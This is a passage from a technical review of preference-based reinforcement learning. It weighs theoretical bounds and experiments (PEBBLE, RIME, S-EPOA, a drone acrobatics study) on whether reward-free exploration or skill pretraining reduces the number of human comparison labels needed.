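Zhan and colleagues print this formula with $2r$ in place of $r$, but the form above follows from their definition, and Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, give the same form for returns of up to $H$. Take an environment with 100 states and 5 actions, and leave out constants and the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$:

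| Maximum return | Features | Bound for Dueling RL | Bound for REGIME | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 503,000 | 2,590 | 194 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.76 million | 2.26 million | 1.2 |
| 1 | 500 | 31.5 million | 6.47 million | 4.9 |

With a maximum return of 1, exploring first reduces the bound 194-fold. With a maximum return of 5, κ rises from about 5 to 150, and learning the reward takes far more data than learning the dynamics. The last row applies when nobody knows which features matter, so each of the 500 combinations of state and action needs its own weight. Exploring first then reduces the bound only about fivefold, even with a maximum return of 1.

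The exponential growth in κ comes from the pairs at the bottom of the Fisher information table. $p(1-p)$ is smallest when the returns of two trajectories are as far apart as possible, and the bound applies this worst value to every query. A 50-step clip from the DeepMind Control Suite can have a return of up to 50, which would make κ about $5 \times 10^{21}$, too large for the theorem to give a useful bound for either method.

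Zhan and colleagues propose asking people to compare two actions in the same state instead. The exponent then depends on how much return a single wrong action can lose, which is usually far less than the return of a whole trajectory. But the labeller has to judge which action would be better if the robot behaved optimally from then on, which is harder than judging which of two clips looks better.

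Even with small returns, the bounds would not reliably predict how many labels are needed. For a maximum return of 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, REGIME's bound is about 259,000 labels before constants, whereas PEBBLE trained an agent to walk with 1,400. Because these are upper bounds, they show that a certain number of labels is enough, but not that an interleaved agent would fail with fewer. The comparison with Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm also favors reward-free exploration, because that algorithm is designed to keep regret low and doesn't try to skip labels.

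Step 2 of REGIME is also hard to compute. Planning algorithms usually work backwards from the last step of an episode, which is possible because a return is a sum of rewards over steps. The distance between two policies' average features is not such a sum, so standard planning cannot find the best pair, as Wu and Sun note. Trying every policy is impractical because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The analysis of REGIME shows that a small set of informative queries exists, but not how to find it in practice.

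### What thorough exploration costs

REGIME's first step requires far more than PEBBLE's ten episodes of exploration. Theorists study this step as a separate problem called reward-free exploration. The agent plays a number of episodes without seeing any reward. It then loses access to the environment, is given a reward function, and must return a policy within ε of the best. The exploration has to be good enough for any reward function.

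Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove that in the worst case this takes at least the order of

$$\frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes when the dynamics may change from one step of the episode to the next. Earlier algorithms already achieve this up to logarithmic factors, so nobody can improve much on it. With 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode and a permitted error of 0.2, it comes to 1.25 billion episodes before constants.

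If the reward is certain to come from a limited list of candidates, the number of episodes required falls by a factor of $S$, to 12.5 million in this example. An agent that knows the reward from the start needs a number of the same order. Most of the episodes in the general case therefore go toward preparing for every conceivable task, and someone who can say roughly what a robot might have to do could avoid many of those episodes.

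The lower bound relies on an environment designed to be difficult. The agent can wait at the start and then choose one of many branches, each leading to an almost uniformly random next state. A reward revealed later may depend on tiny deviations from uniformity in any branch at any time step, so the agent must measure them all. The movements of a simulated robot are much more regular, and exploring them well may take far fewer episodes. These counts also assume a finite number of states, which a robot with continuous joint angles does not have. Zhan and colleagues give a version of REGIME for linear dynamics, in which the transition probabilities also depend linearly on known features. In that version, the number of trajectories no longer depends on $S$, and the bound on labels depends on $d$, κ and ε in the same way as before.

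PEBBLE also explores differently, by maximising entropy. Ridel and Cohen cite an earlier result that this approach needs a number of episodes that grows with $S^5$. To see why, suppose the agent visits a hard-to-reach state with probability 0.01, and this falls to 0.0001. The state's contribution to the entropy, $-p\log p$, drops from 0.046 to 0.001, and slightly more even visits to other states can make up for that loss. The agent can therefore score very well on entropy while learning almost nothing about some states that the task will need. Ridel and Cohen instead start from an objective that sums $\log p$ over all states, actions and time steps. The same fall in probability lowers $\log p$ by 4.6, and the reduction grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

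This may not matter for a walking robot, because most rarely visited states are irrelevant to walking. But it means the proofs about reward-free exploration do not cover the short entropy phase that PEBBLE and its successors use.

Skill discovery has its own guarantee, about starting points rather than labels. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) describes each policy by how often it visits each state. With three states, each policy is a point in a triangle, and the policies possible in the environment fill a convex shape inside it. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one best policy lies at a corner of this shape, and every corner is best for some reward. A perfect set of skills would therefore contain one policy for each corner.

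Maximising mutual information provably places every skill at a corner but in general misses some corners, however many skills the agent learns. Beyond a certain number, further skills are copies of earlier ones. In one example with three states, the method finds only two different skills. A labeller who picks the best of the learned skills may therefore have no good option.

If an agent picks a skill at random, in the right proportions, and follows it, the resulting state distribution is the starting point that minimises the worst-case loss in learning an unknown reward. The loss is the regret after adapting to the reward, plus a penalty for how far the state distribution had to move. The authors call this adaptation idealised because it assumes that the agent can make the ideal adjustment exactly and ignores how it would collect the data. It also assumes that the agent knows the reward.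 The theorem supports using skills to initialise a policy, but it does not show how many labels the agent would need to learn the reward.

### Whether exploration has to come first

REGIME saves labels because nobody labels the trajectories that only teach the agent the dynamics. An agent could also save labels this way while it is querying, by exploring freely and requesting labels for only some of what it sees. Most of the other results suggest that this works about as well.

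*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gave the first bounds of this kind that count comparisons and steps separately. Its algorithm, PEPS, works through the states one at a time, starting with those at the end of an episode. For each state, it gives the agent an artificial reward of 1 for getting there and 0 otherwise. The agent tries one action on one visit and another on the next, each time continuing with the best policy found so far. A person then compares the two results. After enough comparisons, the algorithm settles on the best action for that state and moves on.

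Up to logarithmic factors, PEPS needs on the order of $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. Xu and colleagues obtain the same number for an easier problem, in which a simulator can place the agent in any state. Without the simulator, the agent thus needs more steps to reach states but no extra comparisons. They also show that every algorithm needs at least the order of $SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case, so exploration cannot reduce the worst-case number below that order.

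A second version of PEPS needs fewer steps but more comparisons, by a factor of $S/H$. Xu and colleagues also worked out a two-phase variant of this version, in which the agent learns to reach every state before it asks for any comparisons. The variant improved the bounds only in their logarithmic factors. Artificial rewards direct the exploration in both cases, and completing all of it before the first query made almost no difference to the number of comparisons.

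PEPS requires people's choices to reflect average returns, but this can fail when labellers never make mistakes. Suppose one policy earns 1 in a tenth of its episodes and nothing in the rest, while another always earns 0.01. The first is ten times better on average, but a perfect labeller prefers the second in 90% of comparisons. Xu and colleagues prove that such choices can even form a cycle, in which each of three policies loses to another. An ideal scripted teacher chooses this way too, although the problem arises only if chance strongly affects the results.

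The strongest result for exploring first concerns a different type of label, a judgement of whether a single action was good or bad. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) have the agent collect a pool of experience without rewards, then ask a person to label actions from it. The algorithm selects the action on which two possible patterns of labeller responses can disagree most while nearly agreeing on every action chosen so far. If the labeller's responses depend on $d$ known features, the number of queries is of order $Hd^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With 10 steps and 10 features, that is 1,000 queries before constant factors.

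This number does not depend on ε. Since every action is either good or bad, a limited number of answers is enough to classify nearly all of the pool correctly, and a more accurate policy then requires only more exploration. The proof assumes that, for every action, the labeller's probability of being right exceeds one half by at least a fixed margin. An expert who is always at least 80% reliable has a margin of 0.3. Comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model have no such margin, because the probability of a correct answer approaches one half as two clips become more alike. The result is therefore encouraging for tasks with a clear standard of success, such as landing a backflip, but less so for tasks such as running as fast as possible.

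Even with reward-free exploration, learning from comparisons requires a minimum number of labels in the worst case. Wu and Sun cite a proof that any algorithm with a regret of order $T^{1-\beta}$ over $T$ rounds needs at least the order of $T^{2\beta}$ queries in the worst case. Over 10,000 rounds, reducing the average shortfall per round from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of queries needed from about 100 to about 10,000, ignoring constants. Exploration would not help in the problem used for the proof, because actions there do not affect later states and so there are no dynamics to learn.

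Wu and Sun's own algorithm reaches this limit while mixing queries with exploration. In each round, it draws random reward models consistent with the labels so far and queries a new label only if these models disagree enough about the two latest trajectories. Its query bound, like REGIME's, contains neither $S$ nor $A$. Unlike REGIME, the algorithm runs in a reasonable time when the dynamics are linear. It compares a trajectory from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Wu and Sun recommend this over comparing two trajectories from the same policy, because those look more alike as the policy becomes less random.

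*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) drops the assumption of linear dynamics. In each round, the method fits a reward to the labels, adds random noise to the reward's weights and trains a policy on the noisy reward with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The noise makes the agent try behaviour that might be better. A version designed purely for exploration finds a policy within ε of the best using on the order of $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ labels. This number again doesn't depend on the size of the environment.

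This beats REGIME's $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ when κ is larger than $d$. In the earlier example with 10 features and a maximum return of 1, leaving out the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$, the interleaved method needs about twice as many labels as REGIME (5,090 against 2,590). With a maximum return of 5, it needs about 15 times fewer (150,000 against 2.26 million). The comparison is rough because the two papers define κ slightly differently and treat the length of episodes differently. It also leaves out environment steps, because Schlaginhaufen and colleagues take the reinforcement learning algorithm as given and do not count the steps it uses in each round.

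Their more practical version collects trajectory pairs in batches and selects the most informative ones for labelling, using a measure of coverage much like REGIME's matrix Σ. They tested it on Cartpole, a task in which a cart must balance a pole, with labels generated from the true reward. Over ten runs, it performed about as well as an agent trained on that reward and needed far fewer queries than a version that labelled every pair. Cartpole is much easier than making a robot walk, and the test did not include an agent with a reward-free exploration phase. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that the algorithms people use in practice are not reward-free, and they leave open whether anyone can implement the reward-free methods the theory relies on.

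## Experiments that add or remove a short exploration phase

The proofs do not settle whether a phase as short as PEBBLE's ten episodes saves any labels, so this has to be tested by experiment. In 2021, Lee and colleagues ran two tests comparing agents with and without such a phase. In most cases, agents that explored first did better with the same number of labels. Neither test shows how many labels exploration saves, and several later studies gave the phase to every agent they compared.

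### PEBBLE against the older method

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their version of Christiano and colleagues' system that uses the on-policy algorithm PPO. A perfect scripted teacher answered the queries, and results were averaged over ten runs. On three tasks (Cheetah running, Walker walking and Quadruped walking), PEBBLE received 400, 700 or 1,400 labels and Preference PPO received 1,400 or 2,100.

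With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE performed as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Preference PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. On six robot arm tasks, PEBBLE again matched soft actor-critic and beat Preference PPO, even when Preference PPO had more labels.

PEBBLE clearly needs fewer labels than the older method, but the two differ in at least three ways: PEBBLE explores first, learns off-policy from relabelled experience, and chooses queries by a different rule. For the later B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues gave both methods an exploration phase and the same rule for choosing queries. PEBBLE still did better on most tasks, with especially large gains on the robot arm. This suggests that exploration is not the only reason for PEBBLE's lead. The rest most likely comes from off-policy learning with relabelling.

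### Adding exploration on its own

To separate the effects of relabelling and exploration, Lee and colleagues trained the Quadruped to walk with 1,400 labels, adding first relabelling and then exploration. Relabelling improved performance a lot. With exploration added, the agent learned faster and reached a higher final score. They show both gains as learning curves but don't report numbers for either.

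The extra practice from the exploration phase cannot explain much of the improvement. On the Quadruped, the system collected 70 labels every 20,000 steps, so 1,400 labels took 20 sessions and nearly 400,000 steps. The 10,000 steps of exploration are about 2.5% of that.

Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to more diverse clips, which can help the teacher give the agent a better reward model. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because exploration also supplies a starting policy and experience to relabel. Only the first 70 labels, or 5% of the total, come from comparisons of purely exploratory clips. Later sessions can still draw on these clips, but exploration accounts for only a third of the agent's stored experience at the second session and a fifth at the third.

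In the other test, Lee and colleagues added exploration to Preference PPO. Performance improved on the Quadruped and the Walker, but they report no improvement on the Cheetah. PPO learns only from fresh steps, so it cannot relabel and reuse its exploration data. The improvement must therefore have come from the early clips or the pretrained policy, but the test cannot separate the two. If the policy was mostly responsible, more environment steps might have produced the same improvement without an exploration phase.

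The choice of task probably matters too. Of the three walking and running tasks, the rule for choosing queries made a difference only on the Quadruped. On the Walker and the Cheetah, picking uncertain pairs was no better than picking pairs at random. Easier tasks seem to leave less room for methods that get more out of each label to help, so an ablation on the Quadruped may show a larger effect than one on the Cheetah. Lee and colleagues did not run the ablation on the arm tasks. Those tasks took up to 50,000 labels, so reducing the number needed would help most there.

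### Why these tests don't count the labels saved

Both tests compare scores at a fixed number of labels, so they don't measure how many labels exploration saves. Suppose that, with 700 labels, an agent scores 600 with exploration and 500 without it. If the agent without exploration needs 1,000 labels to reach 600, exploration has saved 300 labels; if it needs 750, exploration has saved only 50. If it levels off at 580 no matter how many labels it gets, more labels can't replace exploration.

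Only tests at several label budgets could distinguish these cases. Lee and colleagues tested the complete method with 400, 700 and 1,400 labels, but they removed exploration only at 1,400. Testing the version without exploration at all three budgets would take 30 runs per task, and a scripted teacher could answer every query.

### Teachers that make errors

A perfect scripted teacher may also hide part of the benefit, because it can rank two nearly identical clips that a person could not. The teachers in B-Pref are meant to be more realistic. They share one formula for the probability of preferring a clip:

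$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\beta G(\sigma^1)} + e^{\beta G(\sigma^0)}}, \qquad G(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of a clip with $H$ steps. The constant β controls how consistently the teacher picks the better clip, from pure guessing at 0 to perfect consistency as β grows without limit. The constant γ controls how much the early part of the clip counts. Each teacher departs from the perfect one in a single respect:

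| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true return |
| Stoc | Chooses at random according to the formula, with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips have a low return |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two returns are close |
| Myopic | Uses γ = 0.9, which puts about two thirds of the weight on the last 10 of 50 steps |

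The Skip teacher's threshold for a "low" return and the Equal teacher's threshold for "close" returns both depend on how well the agent is doing. The threshold is a tenth of the current policy's average return over the length of one clip. If the agent earns 20 per clip, the Equal teacher calls a tie when two returns differ by less than 2. If the agent only twitches and earns 0.45 per clip, the threshold falls to 0.045, so the teacher still chooses between clips with returns of 0.5 and 0.4.

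Unlike these two teachers, people don't get better at telling clips apart when the robot performs worse, so the teachers don't reproduce the difficulty people have with the first queries. Stoc comes closer because it would pick the better of those two clips only 52% of the time. An experiment that removed exploration and used Stoc as the teacher would therefore be especially informative.

Lee and colleagues' B-Pref benchmark cannot show what a short exploration phase adds, because every agent in it explores first. PEBBLE explores for 10,000 steps and Preference PPO for 32,000. Even the agents that learn from the true reward, whose scores are counted as 100%, had this phase. Some of the benchmark's results are still relevant to how exploration might help.

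The tests covered Walker walking, Quadruped walking and two arm tasks (pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole). Both methods often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. On the Quadruped, agents learned more from Equal and Skip than from the perfect Oracle. This may be because Oracle must pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and training then pushes their predicted returns apart as it would for a pair with an obvious winner. Many early clips of twitching are this closely matched, so a perfect teacher may do some harm at that stage that a person who calls ties would avoid.

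Another experiment changed how many of the labels came early. PEBBLE normally collects the same number of labels in every session. Lee and colleagues tried doubling and halving the size of the first session while keeping the total the same, which made little difference in most tasks. If labels on exploratory clips were unusually valuable, the larger first session would probably have helped. A small first session may be enough to get the agent started, or these labels may be no more useful than later ones.

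They also tested whether variety among the queries helps in itself. On the Quadruped, selecting pairs of clips that differed as much as possible from the other selected pairs did no better than random choice, while selecting the pairs with the most uncertain predictions did better. This is weak evidence against the idea that exploration is useful because it produces varied clips. The clips came from agents that had already explored, so random choice may have supplied enough variety.

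The Equal teacher also gave more ties on the uncertain pairs, yet those pairs led to higher scores. A tie can therefore be a useful label, since it can show how the teacher weighs one quality, such as speed, against another.

### When exploration gives way to labels

An agent can lose much of what it gained from exploring once it starts training on labels. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) let a Walker and a Quadruped explore for 20,000 steps, then trained them on labels of which 30% were wrong. Performance dropped sharply at the switch.

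Cheng and colleagues trace the drop to PEBBLE's new value function, which trains on rewards from a reward model that has seen only one batch of labels. The value function adds up predicted rewards over many future steps, so their errors build up. They prove that an average error of δ in the predicted reward can become an error of up to δ/(1 − γ) in the value function, where γ is now the discount factor for future rewards. With the usual value of 0.99, an error of 0.05 per step can grow to 5. The policy then follows this misleading value function and loses what it had learned.

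Their remedy is to train the reward model during exploration as well, before there are any labels. Its target is the exploration reward, rescaled to fit the range of the reward model's output:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r^{\text{int}} - \bar r}{3\sigma_r},\; -1,\; 1\right)$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the exploration rewards. If the mean is -1.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, an exploration reward of -0.75 becomes 0.5. When the first labels arrive, the reward model and the value function both still favour unfamiliar states, so they agree with each other and the agent can keep both. The labels then change the reward model from there. Cheng and colleagues call this a warm start.

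RIME also filters the labels. It sets aside answers that the reward model considers too unlikely, and it reverses an answer to which the model gives a probability below one in a thousand. A scripted teacher that gave wrong answers at a fixed rate produced these results, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Walker, 10% wrong (500 labels) | Walker, 30% wrong (1,000 labels) | Button press, 10% wrong (10,000 labels) | Button press, 30% wrong (20,000 labels) |
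|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| With warm start | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| With filtering | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
| With both (RIME) | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

By itself, the warm start added 72 and 52 points on the Walker, but the runs vary so much that these gains could be chance. It made almost no difference on the button-pressing task. Together with the filter, it added 221 and 284 points on the Walker. Cheng and colleagues explain that the filter screens labels using the reward model's predictions, which are based on very little data at the start. Without a warm start, the filter lowered the Walker's score when 10% of the labels were wrong.

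Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of labels, so the warm start's effect can be roughly compared with that of adding labels. With 30% wrong answers, the full method scored 493 on the Walker with 500 labels, while the version without the warm start scored 457 with 1,000. The warm start therefore helped about as much as doubling the labels. It helped less on the button task, where removing it cut the success rate from 80% to 65%, while halving the labels from 20,000 to 10,000 cut it to 39%. These estimates are loose because each condition had only five runs. All the agents had explored, so the estimates measure the benefit of a better changeover rather than of exploration itself.

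The changeover seems to matter even when every label is correct. With a perfect teacher, RIME scored 959 on the Walker and PEBBLE scored 877. The filter has no wrong labels to remove in this case, so the gain more likely comes from the warm start. On the Quadruped, RIME scored 678 and PEBBLE 620, but PEBBLE's scores varied too much between runs for that difference to mean much.

The Cheetah is again an exception. RIME's average score over five rates of wrong answers was 838 against PEBBLE's 692 on the Walker and 416 against 209 on the Quadruped, but 602 against 605 on the Cheetah. Cheng and colleagues shortened RIME's exploration phase to 2,000 steps on the Cheetah, compared with 9,000 on the other tasks. Together with the lack of a gain in Preference PPO, this suggests that a short exploration phase does little for the Cheetah. But no experiment here removes exploration from PEBBLE on that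 task.

High error rates are realistic for some labellers. When five students with no robotics background judged clips of a one-legged robot learning to backflip, nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts.

### Later studies, and a drone that explores first

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues described exploration followed by preference learning as a widely adopted procedure. Researchers who build on PEBBLE often keep its exploration phase in every version they test. *PRIMT* (2025), which draws feedback from large pretrained models, uses PEBBLE and its exploration phase as the basis for all its methods, with up to 20,000 labels. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares PEBBLE with a new way of training the reward model, and both methods explore first. It uses only 100 labels for the Walker and 1,000 for opening a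 door. The 100-label setting would have been a good one for testing exploration, because a few uninformative queries use up a large share of such a small budget.

These studies also don't establish how long the phase should be. Their phases range from 2,000 to 32,000 steps, and no comparison varies the length while keeping the rest of the method fixed. In the benchmark by Laskin and colleagues, APT was one of the two best methods after 2 million steps of pretraining, 200 times as long as PEBBLE's phase, when agents observed joint positions and velocities. However, those agents then learned from the true reward rather than from preferences.

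Acrobatic flight is a harder test of a short exploration phase. In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to fly continuous vertical loops, then transferred the policies to a real 220-gram drone. They first trained the policies with PEBBLE's entropy reward, before any labels, and then with Preference PPO on 1,000 labels.

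The paper's own additions are to the reward model, which consists of several networks that each predict a range for the reward instead of a single number. The agent gets a random bonus where the networks disagree, and before each round of training the system resets the network that did worst on the newest labels. With a scripted teacher, the full method scored 382, compared with 239 for ordinary Preference PPO and 432 for PPO trained on a handwritten reward.

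Merk and colleagues ran each condition only three times, and they acknowledge that high variance kept them from showing statistical significance across all conditions. The individual additions had mixed effects. Adding the random bonus lowered the drone's score from 281 to 154 but raised the Walker's from 778 to 829. None of their comparisons removes the exploration phase.

Still, the drone's failures show a limit of this kind of exploration. The agents often never got past the first half of a flip, even though they had practised reaching unfamiliar states. A drone can reach many new positions and speeds by drifting, falling or tumbling, and the entropy reward doesn't favour the exact movements that complete a loop. If no early clip contains a loop, the first labels can't include a preference for a full loop over half of one. The first session used 200 labels, a fifth of the total, so poor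 early clips would have wasted many labels. The agents might have done worse without exploration, but it wasn't enough for them to learn the manoeuvre reliably. Merk and colleagues suggest using more sophisticated exploration, or starting with a curriculum of easier tasks.

The drone was also trained with a human labeller, who answered "can't tell" on 64 of 1,064 comparisons. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Excluding ties, the labeller's choices agreed with the handwritten reward 60.7% of the time, yet the drone learned to fly the loops. A scripted teacher based on that reward would often have disagreed with the labeller, so even a precise count of the labels that exploration saves with such a teacher might not hold for this person.

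## Experiments with pretrained skills

The drone agents rarely finished a loop, even after they had practised reaching unfamiliar states. A longer pretraining phase that teaches the agent a set of distinct behaviours might make the first labels more informative. Mu and colleagues proposed this in 2024 with S-EPOA, revised the method in 2025, and tested it with and without skill pretraining.

### How S-EPOA uses its skills

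PEBBLE can choose queries by training three reward models and picking the pairs on which their predicted preferences vary most. Mu and colleagues prove that this disagreement rule tends to pick pairs with similar returns. Suppose each model's estimate of the difference in return is off by a small random amount. When the true difference is 0, an error of 0.1 moves the Bradley-Terry probability by about 0.025. When the difference is 2, the same error moves the probability by about 0.010. The variance of the predictions is therefore almost six times larger for the evenly matched pair, which is also harder for a person to judge.

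S-EPOA looks for pairs that are uncertain but come from skills of different quality:

1. The agent pretrains with APS, without rewards. Each skill is a vector $z$ of 10 numbers.
2. Once labelling begins, an extra network $R(z)$ learns to predict the return of a whole trajectory under skill $z$, according to the current reward model.
3. The system draws random pairs of clips produced by different skills, scores them, and sends the highest-scoring pairs to the teacher.
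4. To choose how the agent behaves, the system samples 50 skills and takes the one with the highest $R(z)$. It repeats this choice after every episode while the policy trains on the learned reward.

The score in step 3 is

$$I = \big(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\big)\,(1 + U)$$

where $U$ is the disagreement between the reward models, and both $U$ and the difference in $R$ are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with maximal disagreement from two equally good skills scores 1 × 2 = 2. A pair with half as much disagreement, from skills that differ by 0.6, scores 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4, so the teacher sees that one first.

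Step 4 avoids a problem with APS, DIAYN and CIC, which all used true rewards to choose a skill for a task. S-EPOA chooses with the reward model, so it needs no labels beyond those it already collects. In the first session, however, neither $R$ nor $U$ is informative yet, so the first batch, like PEBBLE's, depends on how varied the agent's behavior has been so far.

### Separating the pretraining from the choice of queries

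The scripted teacher in these tests compares the true returns of the two full trajectories that the clips come from. If the returns differ by less than a fraction ε of the agent's average return over its last ten trajectories, the teacher answers at random. For example, with ε at 0.3 and a recent average of 400, it answers at random when the returns differ by less than 120.

Mu and colleagues call ε the error rate, but the share of wrong labels can be higher. They measured how many queries had a large enough gap for a real answer when ε was 0.3:

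| Task | Disagreement | Skill-based queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running | 33% | 48% |
| Walker running | 24% | 46% |
| Quadruped walking | 36% | 38% |
| Quadruped running | 25% | 29% |

On Quadruped running, the teacher answered about three quarters of the disagreement queries at random, so around 37% of the labels for disagreement queries would be wrong.

This teacher suits S-EPOA rather well because it errs when the returns of the full trajectories are close, and S-EPOA's score favours pairs whose full-trajectory returns should be far apart. A person sees only the clips, not the full trajectories. The threshold for counting returns as close also shrinks when the agent performs badly, as it does for B-Pref's Equal teacher. But people in a small labelling study did find S-EPOA's pairs easier to tell apart, so the advantage doesn't come only from the teacher's rule.

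Mu and colleagues tested all four combinations of pretraining (on or off) and query rule (skill-based or disagreement) on Quadruped running, with ε at 0.3. Pretraining improved performance substantially under both rules. Among the pretrained agents, those using skill-based queries did better than those using disagreement. Mu and colleagues report learning curves without final scores, so the sizes of these gains are hard to compare.

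Comparing agents with and without pretraining is most useful for the question of labels when both use disagreement to choose queries, because that rule ignores skills. Any gain from pretraining there comes from more varied clips, a better starting policy or extra practice. Mu and colleagues credit the varied clips, which they say lead to a better reward model, but the experiment can't separate the three. With skill-based queries, pretraining may also help because, without it, changing $z$ hardly changes what the agent does, so $R(z)$ has no real differences to rank.

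Comparing the two query rules in pretrained agents isolates the effect of query choice. On this task, the skill-based rule raised the share of answerable queries by only three percentage points, so avoiding unanswerable queries is unlikely to be the main reason it did better.

Mu and colleagues switched pretraining off by setting its length to zero and giving the APS policy random weights. That agent did not get even the 9,000 steps of exploration that they gave PEBBLE. The ablation therefore compares a million steps of skill learning with none, and it does not show how much of the gain a short phase would have produced.

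The timing of the labels also favoured the pretrained agent. On the Quadruped, the system collects 200 labels every 20,000 steps, which exhausts a budget of 2,000 after about 200,000 steps. An agent that starts from random weights therefore gets all its labels early in training and none in the remaining 800,000 steps. Spreading the same ten sessions over the full million steps would have required no extra labels and would probably have given the teacher better clips to compare. Without that control, some of the apparent benefit of pretraining may come from collecting labels later in the agent's training.

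S-EPOA also learned faster and reached higher final performance with a perfect teacher. Mu and colleagues attribute this to skills that are easy to tell apart, but a perfect teacher never confuses two clips, so the gain can't come from fewer labelling errors. More informative comparisons or a better starting policy could explain it.

They also replaced APS with DIAYN and with CIC, and performance stayed about the same. This is surprising, because CIC had far outscored APS when pretraining was followed by training on the true reward. Either preference-based learning needs only some variety of behavior, which all three methods supply, or much of the gain comes from something else they share, such as long practice at moving the robot.

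### Performance at different label budgets

In the main comparisons, S-EPOA beat PEBBLE, RIME and two other methods in most settings. These covered four walking and running tasks at three values of ε, with 1,000 or 2,000 labels, and three robot arm tasks with 30,000 labels each. SURF is the closest to S-EPOA in design. It builds on PEBBLE and uses data augmentation to get more training data from the same labels. S-EPOA uses the same augmentation. When Mu and colleagues removed it, both S-EPOA and the other methods performed worse, so a comparison with plain PEBBLE would not separate the effect of the skills from that of the augmentation.

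They compared S-EPOA with SURF at four budgets, with ε at 0.3, on a task they don't name:

| Labels | S-EPOA | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 444 ± 39 | 404 ± 116 |
| 1,000 | 464 ± 37 | 438 ± 96 |
| 2,000 | 507 ± 19 | 488 ± 22 |
| 10,000 | 569 ± 197 | 468 ± 23 |

In this table, S-EPOA with 500 labels does about as well as SURF with 1,000. If SURF's score rises in a straight line between 1,000 and 2,000 labels, SURF would need about 1,100 labels to match S-EPOA's score at 500 and about 1,500 to match its score at 1,000. S-EPOA therefore needs roughly 500 to 600 fewer labels in each case. At 2,000 labels, S-EPOA scores higher than SURF does at any budget in the table.

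The evidence for these savings is weak. If the spreads are standard deviations over five runs, as in the learning curves, the four leads of 40, 26, 18 and 100 points have standard errors of about 55, 46, 13 and 89, so each lead could be due to chance. SURF scored lower with 10,000 labels than with 2,000, which suggests that the figures are noisy or that further labels help little when so many of them are random.

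The comparison also does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because S-EPOA differs from SURF in how long it pretrains, what it learns during that time, how it chooses queries and how it picks a starting skill. Testing SURF with S-EPOA's pretraining at the same four budgets would show how many of the saved labels are due to pretraining.

### The cost in environment steps

S-EPOA pretrains for 500,000 steps on the Cheetah, the Walker and two of the arm tasks, and for 1,000,000 steps on the Quadruped and the door-opening task. PEBBLE pretrains for 9,000 steps in the same experiments, so S-EPOA's pretraining is 56 to 111 times as long.

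The learning curves evidently leave out these pretraining steps. The curves for walking and running extend from 0 to 1,000,000 steps, and pretraining on the Quadruped would fill that whole range before the first label. By the end of its curve, S-EPOA has taken two million steps on the Quadruped, while PEBBLE has taken just over one million. The claim that S-EPOA learns faster therefore holds only for the period after pretraining. The curves are still useful evidence about labels because both agents receive the same number, but part of S-EPOA's lead could come from taking about twice as many practice steps.

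On a physical robot, the 500,000 to 1,000,000 extra steps would take four to eight hours of uninterrupted movement at the speed used in the labelling study, where a 50-step clip lasts 1.5 seconds. At 750 labels an hour, needing 600 fewer labels would save a person 48 minutes. Using one set of skills for both walking and running on the Quadruped would halve the number of pretraining steps per task.

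### Whether the skills include what people want

S-EPOA can start from a good skill only if pretraining has produced one, and useful behaviour can be rare. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) defined four relevant behaviours for each of four simulated bodies and had a simulated labeller name the behaviour in each clip or mark it irrelevant. When they drew clips at random during skill discovery, only 15% of the Quadruped's labels and 2% of the Hopper's were for a relevant behaviour. At the Hopper's rate, a random pair of clips has about a 4% chance of containing at least one relevant example.

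Their method, SRSD, therefore collects labels while the skills are still forming. It begins with rewards for exploration and for distinct skills, much as CIC does. It then trains a classifier on the labels and adds a third reward for skills classified as relevant. SRSD also uses the classifier to help choose which clips to label next, and this raised the share of relevant labels above 50% for each body.

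Labelling a clip with the behaviour it shows can be more efficient than comparing two clips when there are many behaviours to learn. If half of all clips are irrelevant and the rest are spread evenly over four relevant behaviours, a category label identifies a relevant behaviour half the time. Hussonnois and colleagues count a comparison about one chosen behaviour as informative only if the first clip shows that behaviour and the second does not, which happens 11% of the time. With 16 relevant behaviours, this falls to 3%, while category labels stay at 50%. The advantage disappears for a robot that has only one task to learn.

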